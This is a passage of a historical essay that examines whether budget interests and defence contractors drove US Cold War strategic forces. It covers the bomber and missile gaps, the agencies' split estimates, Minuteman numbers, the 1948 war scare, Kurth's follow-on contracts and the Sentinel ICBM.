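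The fear of a surprise attack explains SAC's total numbers better than its choice of targets. If Soviet bombers had already taken off, an American attack on their airfields would have hit mostly empty runways. Kistiakowsky questioned the need to assign five weapons to such a target in retaliation, and Burke saw no point in attacking "empty bases and missile sites". Planning for high assurance of destroying airfields made much more sense if the United States fired first, while the bombers were still there. A Soviet leader who understood this would also have had a reason to fire early.

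## The bomber gap and the missile gap

SAC's case for a large force depended on how many weapons the Soviet Union could send against SAC's bases. Twice in the 1950s, American officials wrongly believed that the Soviet Union was about to pull ahead, first in long-range bombers and then in ICBMs. Critics of the arms industry have cited these "gaps" ever since, recently to warn about claims of an AI arms race. The gaps also come close to a natural experiment, because the intelligence agencies recorded their disagreements about the same evidence in writing.

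They did this in National Intelligence Estimates (NIEs), the agreed judgements of the American intelligence agencies. An agency that disagreed could add its own view in a footnote. The head of the CIA submitted the estimates, but in the mid-1950s the CIA had no authority to do military analysis. The drafters got almost all their information about Soviet bombers from the Air Force, the service with the most to gain if the Soviet bomber force was large.

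### The bomber gap

At a Moscow air display on 13 July 1955, American attachés counted 28 Bisons, new jet bombers that might be able to reach the United States. Air Force analysts assumed that the Soviets had built about twice that number. They then estimated future production from the Bison factory's floor space, assuming that the factory ran two shifts and would become more efficient with practice, and that the Soviets would open a second one. The 1956 National Intelligence Estimate predicted that within four or five years the Soviets would have 500 bombers able to attack the United States. At one point the Air Force expected 600 to 800 Bisons. This account comes from a chapter by the journalist Fred Kaplan, reprinted by Bird and Bird in *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, a CIA collection.

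The figure of 500 also came from American studies, which had found that the Soviets would need about 500 bombers to hit the targets American analysts thought they wanted to hit. Evidence that the factory could build that many therefore seemed to confirm what the analysts already believed about Soviet aims.

A group of CIA economists under Edward Proctor found the mistake. Their job was to estimate Soviet military spending, which gave them a reason to ask for the bomber data. Photographs of the aircraft showed tail numbers ending in 10 to 14, 20 to 24 and 30 to 34, but none ending in 15 to 19 or 25 to 29. The economists concluded that the factory was building Bisons in batches of five, not ten as the Air Force had assumed. The Air Force replied that the sample was too small to prove this. Army intelligence sided with the economists. By August 1960 the agencies estimated that the Soviet Union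 had 135 heavy bombers and tankers, about a quarter of the 1956 forecast, according to the State Department's *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack Through Mid-1965*.

The Air Force and the Army took the positions the budget explanation predicts. But the CIA had also endorsed the forecast of 500, and its director, Allen Dulles, was slow to give it up. Proctor's economists also had something to gain, since Kaplan describes them as eager to start analyzing strategic forces, work the services had kept to themselves.

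### One missile estimate, then several

The Soviet Union tested an ICBM in August 1957 and used the same kind of rocket to launch Sputnik in October. Late that year, US intelligence agencies estimated that the Soviet Union could have 500 ICBMs by the end of 1962, or a year earlier with a crash programme. The United States planned to have 24 of its own Atlas missiles ready by 1960 and 65 by 1961.

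Kaplan thinks that Air Force intelligence had essentially reused its number for bombers as its number for ICBMs. Howard Stoertz, who worked on the estimates at the CIA, recalled a more innocent origin in *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with Howard Stoertz, 1986* (American Archive of Public Broadcasting, 1986). He said the analysts had picked 100 and 500 arbitrarily and estimated the earliest dates by which the Soviets could reach those numbers. By his account, the estimate described what was possible, although readers could easily take it as a prediction.

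Stoertz also recalled that the agencies were at first "pretty much all on board" with these figures, and Kaplan found no controversy over the 1957 estimate. The budget explanation does not easily account for this agreement. The Army and the Navy were already losing money to the Air Force in 1957 and had the same reason to want a low estimate of Soviet strength as they had in 1960, yet they accepted the figure of 500.

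By the summer of 1958 the evidence had changed, because the Soviets had tested only six ICBMs and then paused. Thomas Lanphier, an executive at Convair, which made the Atlas, told Senator Stuart Symington that there had been many more tests and that officials were hiding them from Dulles. Symington, a former Secretary of the Air Force who was preparing to run for president, took Lanphier to see Dulles in August. A committee under an Air Force colonel looked for the additional tests and found none. Its best guess was that Lanphier's sources had counted tests of shorter-range missiles.

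Lanphier had the clearest financial interest of anyone in the affair, but his intervention did not change the estimate. Stoertz thought Lanphier was partly defending an interest and partly sincere. Lanphier's one good argument came from Convair's experience that a missile needed at least twenty tests before it was ready, so the Soviets could not have 100 missiles by 1959 or 1960 after only six tests. He took this as proof of hidden tests, but Dulles and his staff slowly came to think their forecast was wrong.

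In August 1959 a panel of experts from industry and the services' missile programmes reviewed the evidence on Soviet missiles for the CIA. *Closing the Missile Gap*, a history by the CIA analysts Parkinson and Potter, reports that the panel had expected the Soviets to have made 30 to 40 tests by then, but they had made 25. The panel decided that the Soviet programme was "deliberate", not a crash effort, even though several members worked for firms or offices that would have gained from a bigger threat.

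The agencies split in the next major estimate, in February 1960. Most expected the Soviets to have 350 to 450 ICBM launchers by mid-1963, while the Air Force expected 640. They disagreed much less about mid-1961. The common range was 140 to 200, with the Army and Navy at the low end and the Air Force at 185.

### Three forecasts from the same evidence

Dulles ordered the agencies to re-examine the evidence and settle their differences. The Air Force had a long list of suspected launch sites that it had shown to senior officials but not to the committee responsible for missile intelligence. Colonel Earl McFarland, the Air Force officer who chaired the committee, had to formally request the list from his own service.

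*Reflections on the Soviet Strategic Missile Threat of 1960*, a memoir by a National Security Agency analyst, describes how officers from the different services reviewed the suspected sites together. The first group, chaired by an Army major, reported in April 1960 that the test range at Tyuratam was the only operational ICBM site in the Soviet Union. A second group, chaired by an Air Force major, reviewed every place on the Air Force's list. The analyst thought the members had managed to put their agencies' positions aside. Parkinson and Potter report that, of about 95 locations, the group confirmed only Tyuratam and considered four others possible.

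The agencies stopped agreeing when they had to forecast the size of the Soviet force. In August 1960 they gave up on a single forecast and described three possible Soviet programmes, A, B and C, each measured in operational launchers. The table combines figures from the estimate, CIA's *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961), and Bird and Bird. The last row gives the actual number of Soviet launchers, as analysts reconstructed it later in the 1960s.

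| Programme | Who thought it nearest the truth | Mid-1960 | Mid-1961 | Mid-1963 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Director of Central Intelligence | Between B and C | 150 | 400 |
| B | Air Force | 35 | 200 | 700 |
| C | Army and Navy | A few | 50 | 200 |
| Actual launchers | | 4 | 4 | 91 |

According to Kaplan, the Army and Navy forecast 125 for mid-1962, and the true figure was 38. He says their low numbers appeared in the February estimate, but they match programme C, which the two services adopted in August.

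The State Department and two Pentagon offices, one of them the Joint Staff's intelligence directorate, expected the Soviet force to fall between the CIA's figure and the Air Force's, and to be nearer the Air Force's through 1961. The State Department had no missiles to buy, so its position counts against the idea that only a budget interest could produce an estimate as high as the Air Force's.

For planners, the difference between programmes A and B was small. The Soviets could be confident of severely damaging most of SAC's bases in one salvo by the middle of 1961 on the Air Force's forecast, and by the end of that year on the CIA's. Only programme C, which gave the Soviets enough missiles in 1961 to destroy the main American cities but not SAC's bases, implied a different policy.

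### The satellites and Ellsberg's four missiles

American spy satellites returned their first usable photographs of the Soviet Union in August 1960, a few weeks after the three-way estimate. In the spring of 1961 Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel spying for the CIA and the British, reported that the Soviet ICBM force was practically non-existent and that Premier Nikita Khrushchev had been bluffing. In June most of the agencies cut their figure for mid-1961 to between 50 and 100 launchers. The State Department put it at 75 to 125, the Air Force at 120 or more, and the Army and Navy at "a few".

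The photographs taken that summer settled the matter for everyone except the Air Force. The State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961) contains the full estimate of 21 September 1961, which put the Soviet force at 10 to 25 launchers and projected 75 to 125 for mid-1963. The true number fell within the projected range. According to the estimate, Soviet leaders had decided in about 1958 to deploy only a few of their first ICBMs, which were too cumbersome to use in large numbers, and to wait for a smaller missile. The Air Force dissented, estimating about 50 launchers in mid-1961 and 250 in mid-1963.

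Daniel Ellsberg, who then worked at the Pentagon, has often said that the new estimate gave the Soviets four ICBMs. In Truthdig's *Daniel Ellsberg*, he recalls that someone showed it to him in September 1961, although he lacked the clearance, and that the number was "Not 40, not 160, not 1000, but 4". The declassified text does not contain that figure for the Soviet force. Its drafters allowed that the Soviets might have only "a few" launchers, at Tyuratam and perhaps at Plesetsk in the north, where there could be as few as two. Later analysis did arrive at four, and Day's *Of myths and missiles* also gives it as the true total. Ellsberg was therefore right about the Soviet force, but he probably remembered the later figure as part of the 1961 document, unless someone gave him a lower number in conversation.

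His other numbers are less reliable. He recalls that in 1961 the CIA estimated about 120 ICBMs, the State Department about 160 and the Air Force many more. But in June 1961 the figure of 120 was the Air Force's, and he may have been remembering the previous year's estimates. He also says that the satellites had by then covered all the possible sites, but the drafters claimed good coverage of just over half of the most likely areas.

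Ellsberg recalled hearing, on a visit to SAC headquarters in August 1961, that its commander, General Thomas Power, believed the Soviets had 1,000 ICBMs. This is more plausible than it sounds, because Kaplan writes that some SAC intelligence officers were already talking of up to 1,000 in 1957. SAC's briefers argued that the Soviets were hiding missiles in barns and medieval monasteries, but Air Force headquarters did not accept this.

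The tiny ICBM force in the September estimate was good evidence that the Soviets had not tried to build a force for a surprise attack on the United States. It was much weaker evidence about their aims in Europe. Ellsberg concluded from it that they were not eager to take Western Europe, but the same estimate credited them with 250 to 300 launchers for medium-range missiles, most of them within range of Europe.

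### Budget interest and honest error

In 1960, every agency overestimated how many missile launchers the Soviet Union would have, including the Army and Navy, which wanted a low number. Those two expected 50 launchers in mid-1961, more than ten times the real figure. Because all the agencies made this error, it needs an explanation that applies to all of them, and there were several.

Nobody had much evidence about how many missiles the Soviets had deployed. The U-2 spy plane could photograph only narrow strips of an enormous country, and Eisenhower suspended its flights for sixteen months because of Soviet protests and his hopes for arms control. The Soviets shot one down on 1 May 1960, on a flight that would have covered Plesetsk and another suspected missile site. Analysts could detect Soviet missile tests much better than missile bases, so they knew the Soviets had a good rocket but had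 to guess how many were deployed.

Khrushchev encouraged the CIA's analysts to guess high. In February 1959 he announced that the Soviet Union had organised mass production of ICBMs, and by June they were treating this as fact. Stoertz said that Sputnik and the successful tests had made a crash programme look likely, especially since American engineers were having so much trouble with their own missiles. No country had yet deployed an ICBM force, so analysts did not know how much work it took. After consulting American contractors, they later calculated that a force of 500 missiles would require up to half a million construction workers, and somebody should have noticed that many.

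These causes explain why the estimates were too high, but not why the Air Force's was the highest. The CIA's error can serve as a rough measure of how much of the Air Force's error was honest. For mid-1961, the Air Force's forecast was too high by 196 launchers and the CIA's by 146, so the CIA shared about three-quarters of the Air Force's error. For mid-1963, the Air Force's forecast was too high by 609 and the CIA's by 309, so the shared part fell to about half. The Air Force's additional error grew as the forecasts looked further ahead and became harder to check. This is consistent with budget interests mattering most where evidence was thinnest, although a belief about Soviet intentions would have the same effect.

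The Air Force did hold such a belief. Its intelligence chief wrote in the August 1960 estimate that Soviet leaders would not be content with deterrence and would seek military superiority. Stoertz knew some of the Air Force officers and was convinced that most of them were sincere. A SAC officer thought it sensible for a great power to build a large missile force, so he expected the Soviets to build one, as they eventually did. Stoertz criticised the Air Force for holding on to its original estimate for too long. He saw the pauses in Soviet testing as a sign of difficulties or a slower programme, but the Air Force saw them as a sign that the Soviets were preparing to deploy.

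Some of this was ordinary worst-case planning, which can occur without any budget interest. In June 1961 Roger Hilsman, the State Department's intelligence chief, wanted the estimate to include the largest force the Soviets could have as well as the probable one. But the Air Force presented programme B as the most likely Soviet programme rather than a worst case, and caution cannot justify that.

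The strongest evidence for the budget explanation is how the forecasts changed during 1960. Between February and August the agencies had searched the suspected sites and found no operational base outside the test range. The Air Force nevertheless raised its forecast for mid-1963 from 640 to 700, which served its interest but went against the evidence. The Army and Navy cut theirs for mid-1961 from about 140 to 50, while the CIA hardly changed its own. Parkinson and Potter note that the August estimate had 36 dissenting footnotes, which supported the short-term interests of the individual services.

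The Army and Navy also shifted their estimates towards their budget interests, but the evidence supported the shift. Few people in the CIA or the Air Force took them seriously, partly because a low estimate of Soviet missiles obviously suited them. The Navy also had a poor record, since the head of its intelligence office had refused for years to believe that the Soviets had an atomic bomb. But the Army argued that the failure to find missile bases was itself evidence, and that ignoring it led to "unrealistic over-estimation". This argument was sound, though the Army's budget interest can help explain why it was willing to make it.

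Better evidence eventually led even the Air Force to lower its estimates. Between June and September 1961, it cut its figure for Soviet launchers in mid-1961 from at least 120 to about 50, and its forecast for mid-1963 from 550 to 250. The new figures were still too high, and still the highest of any agency's. Budget interest did not create the missile gap, but it seems to have made the Air Force slower to correct its estimates and added to an error that most of Washington had made.

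### What Eisenhower approved

After Sputnik, Eisenhower's government started or sped up about a dozen strategic attack programmes at once, according to Bird and Bird. The Gaither report of late 1957 was one of several sources of pressure on Eisenhower. Written by a committee of outside advisers, it warned, as the RAND analyst Albert Wohlstetter had, that a surprise attack could destroy SAC's bombers on the ground. Symington campaigned for the report's publication.

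Air Force leaders at first disliked the argument that their bases were vulnerable. Kaplan thinks they accepted it once they saw it justified buying more bombers. Keeping some bombers in the air would also wear them out sooner, so SAC would need new ones. The Air Force accepted plans to disperse its aircraft and keep some flying, but continued to resist hardened shelters.

But the Air Force's inflated estimates are hard to blame for the decisions of 1957 and 1958, because the agencies still agreed with one another then. The Air Force did not depart from the shared estimate until February 1960. Anyone with a radio could hear Sputnik, so no service had to exaggerate it. The Air Force's interest may have affected which programmes Eisenhower chose, but Sputnik and the shared estimate are enough to explain why he gave way.

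Eisenhower was better at resisting the talk of a missile gap, which began in 1958. He asked his staff secretary, General Andrew Goodpaster, what had happened to the bomber gap. Goodpaster reported that it had depended on a second Bison factory that the Soviets never built and on other mistaken assumptions about production. Eisenhower then felt more confident about doubting the missile gap. In January 1960 his Defense Secretary, Thomas Gates, told Congress that there was no missile gap because the agencies were now estimating what the Soviets intended to do instead of what they could do. Symington replied that officials had adjusted the intelligence to balance the budget. He was accusing Eisenhower of having a budget interest too, in spending less.

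Eisenhower could not publish his best evidence, because it came from U-2 flights so secret that nobody in Congress knew about them. Most Democrats heard only the Air Force's numbers. RAND's analysts also had to rely on what the Air Force gave them, because the CIA stopped sharing its estimates with contractors after the 1958 estimate, and so they missed the lower forecasts that followed. They thought they were being cautious when they tested their conclusions against an attack by 150 or 250 Soviet missiles instead of 500, but almost none of them knew that the Army and Navy expected only 50. This gave the Air Force real influence, because these analysts wrote the most respected studies of American vulnerability and had no other source of information. Some of their ideas, and Ellsberg himself, went to Washington with the next administration.

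### Kennedy's use of the gap

John F. Kennedy made the missile gap an issue in the 1960 election. Day shows that Dulles briefed him for more than two hours on 23 July 1960, on subjects including Soviet missiles, although Kennedy is often excused on the grounds that he had not seen the secret intelligence. When Kennedy asked how the United States stood in the missile race, Dulles told him to ask the Defense Department.

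The briefing would not have proved Kennedy wrong, however. A week later the CIA forecast that the Soviets would have 150 ICBMs in mid-1961, more than twice the 65 Atlas missiles that the United States had planned for that year. Only the Army and Navy's forecast of 50 implied no gap. The NSA analyst, who had spent that year looking for Soviet missile bases, thought that Kennedy had just repeated the estimates of the time. Kennedy gained votes by claiming there was a gap, or hoped to, but he could have made the claim without the Air Force's exaggerated estimate.

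Early in 1961, Kennedy's officials acted on the claim of a missile gap by proposing to add $1,088 million to the fiscal 1962 budget for strategic forces and air defence, according to figures published by the State Department. This was more than half of the new money they wanted for defence. Intelligence officials had not yet settled how many missiles the Soviets had, so these increases, unlike the later ones, had some support in the estimates.

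### Why 1,000 Minuteman missiles

The September 1961 estimate arrived while Robert McNamara was deciding which strategic weapons to buy in fiscal 1963. A table published by the National Security Archive compares his recommendations with those of the service chiefs. The Air Force wanted 600 Minuteman missiles in hardened silos and no Polaris missiles. The Navy wanted 160 Polaris missiles. The Joint Chiefs together then proposed 300 Minuteman and 128 Polaris. McNamara recommended 100 Minuteman and 96 Polaris, plus 50 Minuteman on mobile launchers.

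Each service thus asked for the largest numbers of the weapons it operated itself, as the budget explanation predicts, and the joint proposal looks like a bargain between them. But McNamara cut that proposal sharply, so if we judge by that year's order alone, the services' pressure did not control the decision.

According to Ellsberg, the Air Force would eventually accept no fewer than 1,600 Minuteman missiles in total, and McNamara bargained it down to 1,400 while privately aiming for 1,000. He kept this target from the Air Force because he expected open revolt in Congress if it became known. Ellsberg's memory is still the only evidence for the private target. The Air Force lost most of what it asked for, but if McNamara thought about 400 missiles were enough, as Ellsberg also recalls, its allies in Congress kept the force far above the number he considered necessary.

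The official estimate of September 1961 allowed for up to 125 Soviet launchers by mid-1963 and at most 150 more a year after that, or about 425 by mid-1965. A thousand Minuteman missiles were more than twice as many, without counting Polaris, Atlas or the bombers. American planners who only wanted to match the Soviet force could not have justified 1,000, but they could have asked for 850 if they wanted to fire two missiles at every Soviet launcher. The number therefore also depended on whether the United States meant to deter an attack or to destroy Soviet forces in a war.

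The Minuteman programme does show one sign of budget interest, since it outlasted the fear that had helped to justify it. Bird and Bird think the new intelligence gave officials a basis for rationalising weapons purchases in 1962 and 1963, and McNamara held the Air Force far below the 10,000 missiles that Ellsberg says it wanted. But he did not reduce the programme to fit a Soviet force of 10 to 25 launchers. Kennedy had campaigned on the need for more missiles, and Ellsberg says McNamara and Kennedy thought it politically impossible to shut down the production line. Votes, jobs and the Air Force's budget were all reasons to continue the programme, and the available evidence does not show how much each mattered.

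Inertia also played a part. Raymond Garthoff, an intelligence official, took part in a study of what the new estimates meant for American forces. According to Ellsberg's account of Garthoff's later book, the group concluded that the planned forces were still adequate, but nobody asked whether they were now more than the United States needed.

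## Aircraft makers and follow-on contracts

Manufacturers have played only small parts in the disputes described so far. Du Pont took on the Savannah River reactors for a fee of one dollar, and a Convair executive failed to change the estimate of Soviet missiles. But a manufacturer can want something the armed services do not. The Air Force wants bombers and may not care much who builds them, while an aircraft company needs the order for its own factory. If contractors drive the arms race, their need for work should have led the government to buy weapons it would not otherwise have bought.

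### The war scare of 1948

In *Harry S. Truman and the War Scare of 1948* (1993), the historian Frank Kofsky argued that President Truman, Secretary of State George Marshall and Secretary of Defense James Forrestal invented a danger of war with the Soviet Union, partly to save the aircraft industry from collapse. Daniel Ellsberg, who read Kofsky after finishing *The Doomsday Machine*, went further and called the Cold War "a marketing campaign for selling war planes". He reasoned that the manufacturers needed an enemy with many targets, and that only the Soviet Union fit that description once America had occupied Germany and Japan.

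The companies were in trouble. *The Jet Makers*, a history of the aerospace industry from 1945 to 1972, reports that their sales just after the war were twice what they had been in 1939, but their overheads had apparently grown even more. Twelve of them had a combined loss in both 1946 and 1947. Eight companies offered the airlines 27 designs while the government was selling off its wartime transports at bargain prices. The manufacturers also tried making canoes, kitchen appliances and motor scooters, mostly without success. By late 1947 they had spent their wartime reserves and could no longer claim tax relief for their losses. They appealed for help to the Finletter Commission, which Truman had set up to advise on air policy.

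History News Network's *Did Harry Truman Use Scare Tactics to Get the Marshall Plan Approved?* summarises Kofsky's account of what followed. On 10 March 1948 Marshall used the suspicious death of Czechoslovakia's foreign minister to warn of communist terror there, and a week later Truman accused the Soviet Union of violating wartime agreements. The administration also showed members of Congress a secret telegram in which General Lucius Clay reported a new, warlike attitude among Soviet officials. On 22 March Forrestal asked for another $3 billion in military funds, which financed a 57 per cent increase in money for buying aircraft. By then Truman and Marshall had softened their tone. The CIA and the State Department's planners had both thought the communist takeover in Czechoslovakia was a defensive reaction to the Marshall Plan, the American aid programme for Western Europe.

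Officials manufactured some of the alarm. Clay later said he had written his telegram because an Army general wanted something to show Congress in support of the draft. Aircraft makers such as Boeing gained from the scare, but the Army promoted it to get soldiers, and Marshall to win votes for his aid plan.

The plan to revive the industry was also public before the scare began. The Finletter Commission had recommended steady orders to keep the manufacturers going and to provide a base for wartime mobilisation. On 16 February, *Trebling Military Plane Production Urged in Acc Report to Truman* (Hotz, 1948) covered another official proposal for far more aircraft. According to *The Boeing Company and the Military-Metropolitan-Industrial Complex, 1945-1953*, leaders of the new Air Force wanted the same thing because they knew how much they depended on the industry. The scare may have made Congress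 more willing to pay, but the rescue did not need it to be considered. The rescue also had a military purpose, since a government that expects to need thousands of aircraft in a war has good reason to keep the factories and designers together in peacetime.

Historians disagree about what Truman believed. History News Network reports that Robert Ferrell rejects Kofsky's evidence, citing a letter in which Truman told his wife that war might start within thirty days. T. Michael Ruddy accepts that the administration manipulated relations with Moscow for domestic benefit. Kofsky points out that the United States kept selling combat planes and engine parts to the Soviet Union throughout the scare, which counts against Ferrell's view. But the Truman Library Institute notes that many powerful people in Washington in 1948 thought all-out war was inevitable, so Truman would not have been unusual if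 he feared it.

Kofsky's argument is plausible for the size and timing of one budget request, but Ellsberg's version, which covers the whole Cold War, is much harder to defend. The Air Force wanted seventy combat wings and still did not have them when the Korean War began. Ten aircraft companies sold nine times as much in 1954 as in 1947, but the Berlin blockade, the Soviet atomic test and the Korean War had taken place in between. *The US Defense Industrial Base*, published by the defence think tank CSBA, argues that the Cold War and the North Korean invasion made a large peacetime arms industry more or less unavoidable for a country that meant to lead the West. That may be too strong, since the country could have had a smaller industry, but aircraft makers did not cause the invasion.

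### Curtiss-Wright and the firms that got help

The decline of the Curtiss-Wright Corporation shows that political influence was not enough to win aircraft orders. It was the largest American aircraft manufacturer when the war ended, according to HistoryNet's *The Airplane Division of Curtiss-Wright Corporation*, and had built 29,269 aeroplanes since 1940. Only General Motors had held more defence contracts. Another HistoryNet article describes how the company used lobbyists, legislators and influential friends to get its way. Yet it completed its last airframe, a prototype jet night fighter, in early 1948, at about the time of the war scare. It dismissed its aircraft engineers in 1950 and closed its last assembly plant in March 1951, nine months into the Korean War, while the rest of the industry was expanding.

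Curtiss-Wright's managers caused much of the company's trouble. According to *The Jet Makers*, its president expected a post-war depression, so he saved cash and was cautious about new designs, none of which the military bought. A later president, a production expert from Ford, saw little use for a large design staff and cut it. The company survived by making engines and later by working as a subcontractor.

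Curtiss-Wright's exit shows that the government will not keep every large, well-connected contractor in business as an aircraft maker. Officials may still favour companies that are short of work and able to design what the services want. Curtiss-Wright had money but was losing its designers, so it was a poor candidate for either a rescue or a contract.

Other firms did get help. Convair had no significant production orders in 1947, and the Air Force's purchase of the B-36 bomber saved it. Northrop relied on a government loan after the Air Force cancelled its flying-wing bombers in 1949. The Martin company, which had lost money on airliners and annoyed the Air Force by siding with the Navy against the B-36, needed a second government loan in 1951. Stuart Symington, the former Secretary of the Air Force who then ran the lending agency, refused, saying that the industry had too many firms, but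 Truman overruled him. The lenders insisted that the founder, Glenn Martin, leave the company.

Loans like these matter for the budget explanation because they kept factories open without committing the government to a particular weapon. Convair is the only one of these three cases in which a bomber order rescued the manufacturer, and even there, the Air Force had wanted an intercontinental bomber since the war.

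### Kurth's follow-on imperative

James Kurth, a political scientist at Swarthmore College, found a more regular pattern in the contracts of the 1960s and 1970s. He presented it to Congress in September 1977, in hearings published as the Joint Committee on Defense Production's *Defense Industrial Base* (1977). When one of the big production lines was about to run out of work, the government gave it a new contract, usually within a year of the old one ending. The new weapon was normally better than the old one but similar in structure, so the same engineers and machines could make it. Kurth called this the "follow-on imperative". He thought it often reversed the official order of procurement, in which a service decides that it needs a weapon, asks several companies for bids and picks the most cost-effective design.

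He identified nine major lines, counting two divisions of Lockheed and two of McDonnell Douglas as separate lines. The table uses his dates, some of which mark the start of development and others the start of production.

| Production line | Main orders in sequence | One changeover |
|---|---|---|
| General Dynamics | B-58 bomber, F-111 fighter-bomber, F-16 fighter | B-58 ended and F-111 development began in 1962 |
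| Rockwell (formerly North American) | B-70 bomber, then B-1 bomber; Apollo spacecraft, then space shuttle | Apollo ended and shuttle development began in 1972 |
| Boeing | Minuteman, Minuteman III, MX missile | Minuteman ended and Minuteman III production began in 1968 |
| Lockheed Missiles and Space | Polaris, Poseidon, Trident missiles | Polaris ended and Poseidon production began in 1968 |
| Lockheed-Georgia | C-130, C-141, C-5A transports, then modifications | C-141 ended and C-5A production began in 1968 |
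| McDonnell | F-4 fighter, F-15 fighter | F-4 ended in 1972, F-15 production began in 1973 |
| Douglas | Nike Zeus and Spartan anti-missile missiles, then C-15 transport | Nike Zeus ended and Spartan development began in 1965 |
| Grumman | Parts of the F-111 and Apollo, then F-14 fighter | Both subcontracts ended and F-14 production began in 1972 |
| Vought | F-8 fighter, A-7 attack aircraft | F-8 ended and A-7 production began in 1966 |

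Aerospace companies had few other ways to keep their workers busy. They built to a precision that most civilian customers did not want to pay for, and their salesmen knew more about government agencies than about consumers. Airliners were the obvious alternative, but General Dynamics lost so much on its Convair 880 that, in Kurth's view, it needed the F-111 to escape bankruptcy. The L-1011 airliner later left Lockheed dependent on government loan guarantees. Many senior officers regarded a large production line as a national resource and thought it reckless to let one close.

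Kurth said that the follow-on pattern could explain the company and the type of weapon in 15 of 17 major contracts from 1960 to 1977. That count is generous, because three of the 15 fit poorly. He admitted that the F-111, a large fighter-bomber, was not an obvious successor to the B-58, a small bomber. Development of the B-1 began six years after the B-70 program had ended. A third contract covered changes to transports that Lockheed had already built. Without these three, the pattern still fits 12 of the 17 contracts.

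Kurth's choice of companies also favored his theory. He studied the lines that had become or remained large by the 1970s, which were the ones that had kept getting orders. His list omits Republic Aviation, which made the F-105 fighter-bomber. Republic needed the F-111 contract when F-105 production ended, but it lost the competition and was then absorbed by Fairchild. Under Kurth's rule, Republic had at least as good a claim to the contract as General Dynamics, because the F-111 resembled the F-105 more than General Dynamics' B-58. Fairchild itself had repeatedly tried to sell the Air Force a successor to its C-119 transport, but had lost that market to Lockheed's C-130.

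Senator William Proxmire, who chaired the hearing, asked Kurth how he knew that the best company had not won, since experience with one missile should help a firm design the next. Kurth replied that in three cases the official board that compared the bids had preferred a different company on technical grounds, and higher officials had overruled it. Boeing lost the F-111 to General Dynamics and the C-5A to Lockheed, and Martin lost Apollo to North American. The government had kept the boards' choices in other cases secret. These three cases rule out the explanation that the engineers' favourite won, but the officials could have had reasons other than saving the winning company.

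Jacques Gansler, a former Pentagon official who testified beside Kurth, accepted that firms in need of work tended to win it but offered a different reason. He argued that a company running out of orders puts its best people on the next proposal and offers a very low price, sometimes below its likely cost, while a company that has just won a contract needs its best people elsewhere. On this account, the "lean and hungry" firm wins by making the better offer. Gansler also gave a recent counterexample in which Boeing's Vertol division badly needed a Navy helicopter order, but the Pentagon chose a rival already due to build more than 1,000 similar machines because adding 300 to that line was cheaper. Kurth agreed that Gansler's explanation would fit some of his own cases.

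### Which firm, or how many weapons?

Kurth's table lists when contracts began and ended but not how many weapons the government bought, so his pattern mainly shows who gets the work and when. Someone who knew in 1961 that Boeing would keep making missiles could not have predicted from that whether the Air Force would get 400 Minutemen or 1,000.

Kurth counted Rockwell's B-1 as a success for the theory because it followed the company's B-70. But the government built only two B-70s before cancelling the aircraft, and President Carter cancelled production of the B-1 in 1977, after perhaps four prototypes. President Reagan later revived the B-1 and bought 100. Rockwell had the same interest in selling bombers under both presidents, but they made opposite decisions.

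Keeping too many companies in business can reduce the number of weapons bought. Gansler testified that spare capacity in the aircraft industry was adding to the Pentagon's costs, and Proxmire mentioned an estimate that surplus suppliers cost nearly half a billion dollars a year. Most of the aircraft industry's waste was in labour costs rather than idle buildings. Gansler thought Congress could have bought more aeroplanes for the same money if there had been fewer firms. So if the defence budget is fixed, saving every production line wastes taxpayers' money and tends to slow an arms race in numbers. It speeds one up only if Congress adds money to keep the lines open, which Gansler said Congress had done by paying for years of production that the Pentagon had not requested.

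Each successor was supposed to be better than the weapon it replaced, so a contractor that needed a new missile every few years could help drive a race in quality even if the number of silos never changed. Kurth worried in 1977 that successive generations of more accurate ICBMs might tempt one side to strike first.

Kurth later tested this explanation against strategic and bureaucratic ones in *Why We Buy The Weapons We Do* (1984) and concluded that no single theory was adequate. His main difficulty was MIRV, which lets one missile carry several warheads to separate targets. His testimony had counted Minuteman III and Poseidon, the first American missiles with MIRV, as follow-on contracts. But a production line's need for work does not explain why each missile should carry more warheads. Kurth thought that strategy and the interests of the military services probably explained that better.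 MIRV multiplied the number of warheads and made missiles more threatening to an enemy's silos, so the follow-on theory is weakest in explaining one of the most dangerous decisions of the period it covers.

### Districts and jobs

Kurth pointed out that six of his nine production lines were in California, Texas and New York, which have many electoral votes. Members of Congress also cared about individual factories. In 1977 the government still owned 89 defence plants. Gansler said that the Pentagon was trying to sell them and that Congress was the main obstacle.

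Factories, however, are easier to protect than weapons programmes. Carter cancelled the B-1 even though doing so put 9,000 people out of work overnight, by Proxmire's figure, and many of Rockwell's operations were in southern California, in the most politically valuable of those states. In 1996 McDonnell Douglas, which made the F-15, lost the competition for the next generation of fighters and soon merged with Boeing, as Air & Space Forces Magazine's *What's Left of the Defense Industry* recounts. Its large factories and many friends in Congress did not secure the aircraft contract it needed.

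Lockheed-Georgia was so short of orders in 1977 that some people suggested turning its C-5A transport into a platform for launching missiles. Kurth doubted that this was a sensible way to deliver missiles to the Soviet Union. He also expected pressure to let Vought export its A-7, and mentioned a recent proposal to sell some to Pakistan, which would have upset India. Such sales can contribute to an arms race between two other countries, even when the United States buys none of the aircraft itself.

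Over time, the survival of manufacturers became an official argument as well as a private one. In 1977 Gansler thought the country had too many aircraft companies. By the time he became the Pentagon's acquisition chief, mergers had left so few firms that he opposed further reductions in key parts of the industry, according to the Cato Institute's *Defense Monopoly*. Officials who want several bidders for the next weapon have to give the losing companies enough work to stay in business.

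### The Sentinel missile

Sentinel, the Air Force's planned replacement for Minuteman III, is a direct descendant of the missiles in Kurth's table. Kurth predicted in 1977 that there would be enormous pressure to give Boeing another missile. Forty years later, Boeing and Northrop Grumman were the two companies developing a successor, as Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Replacing Minuteman* (2017) reported. Boeing then withdrew from the competition, as *Boeing’s Dropping Bid for Next-Generation ICBM Represents Shrinking Industrial Base* (Watkins and Royce, 2019) describes, and Northrop Grumman got the work. The follow-on ICBM thus went to a different manufacturer, which fits Gansler's view better than Kurth's. Gansler thought that habit, rather than a wish to save a particular company, leads armed services to study a new version of whatever they already have.

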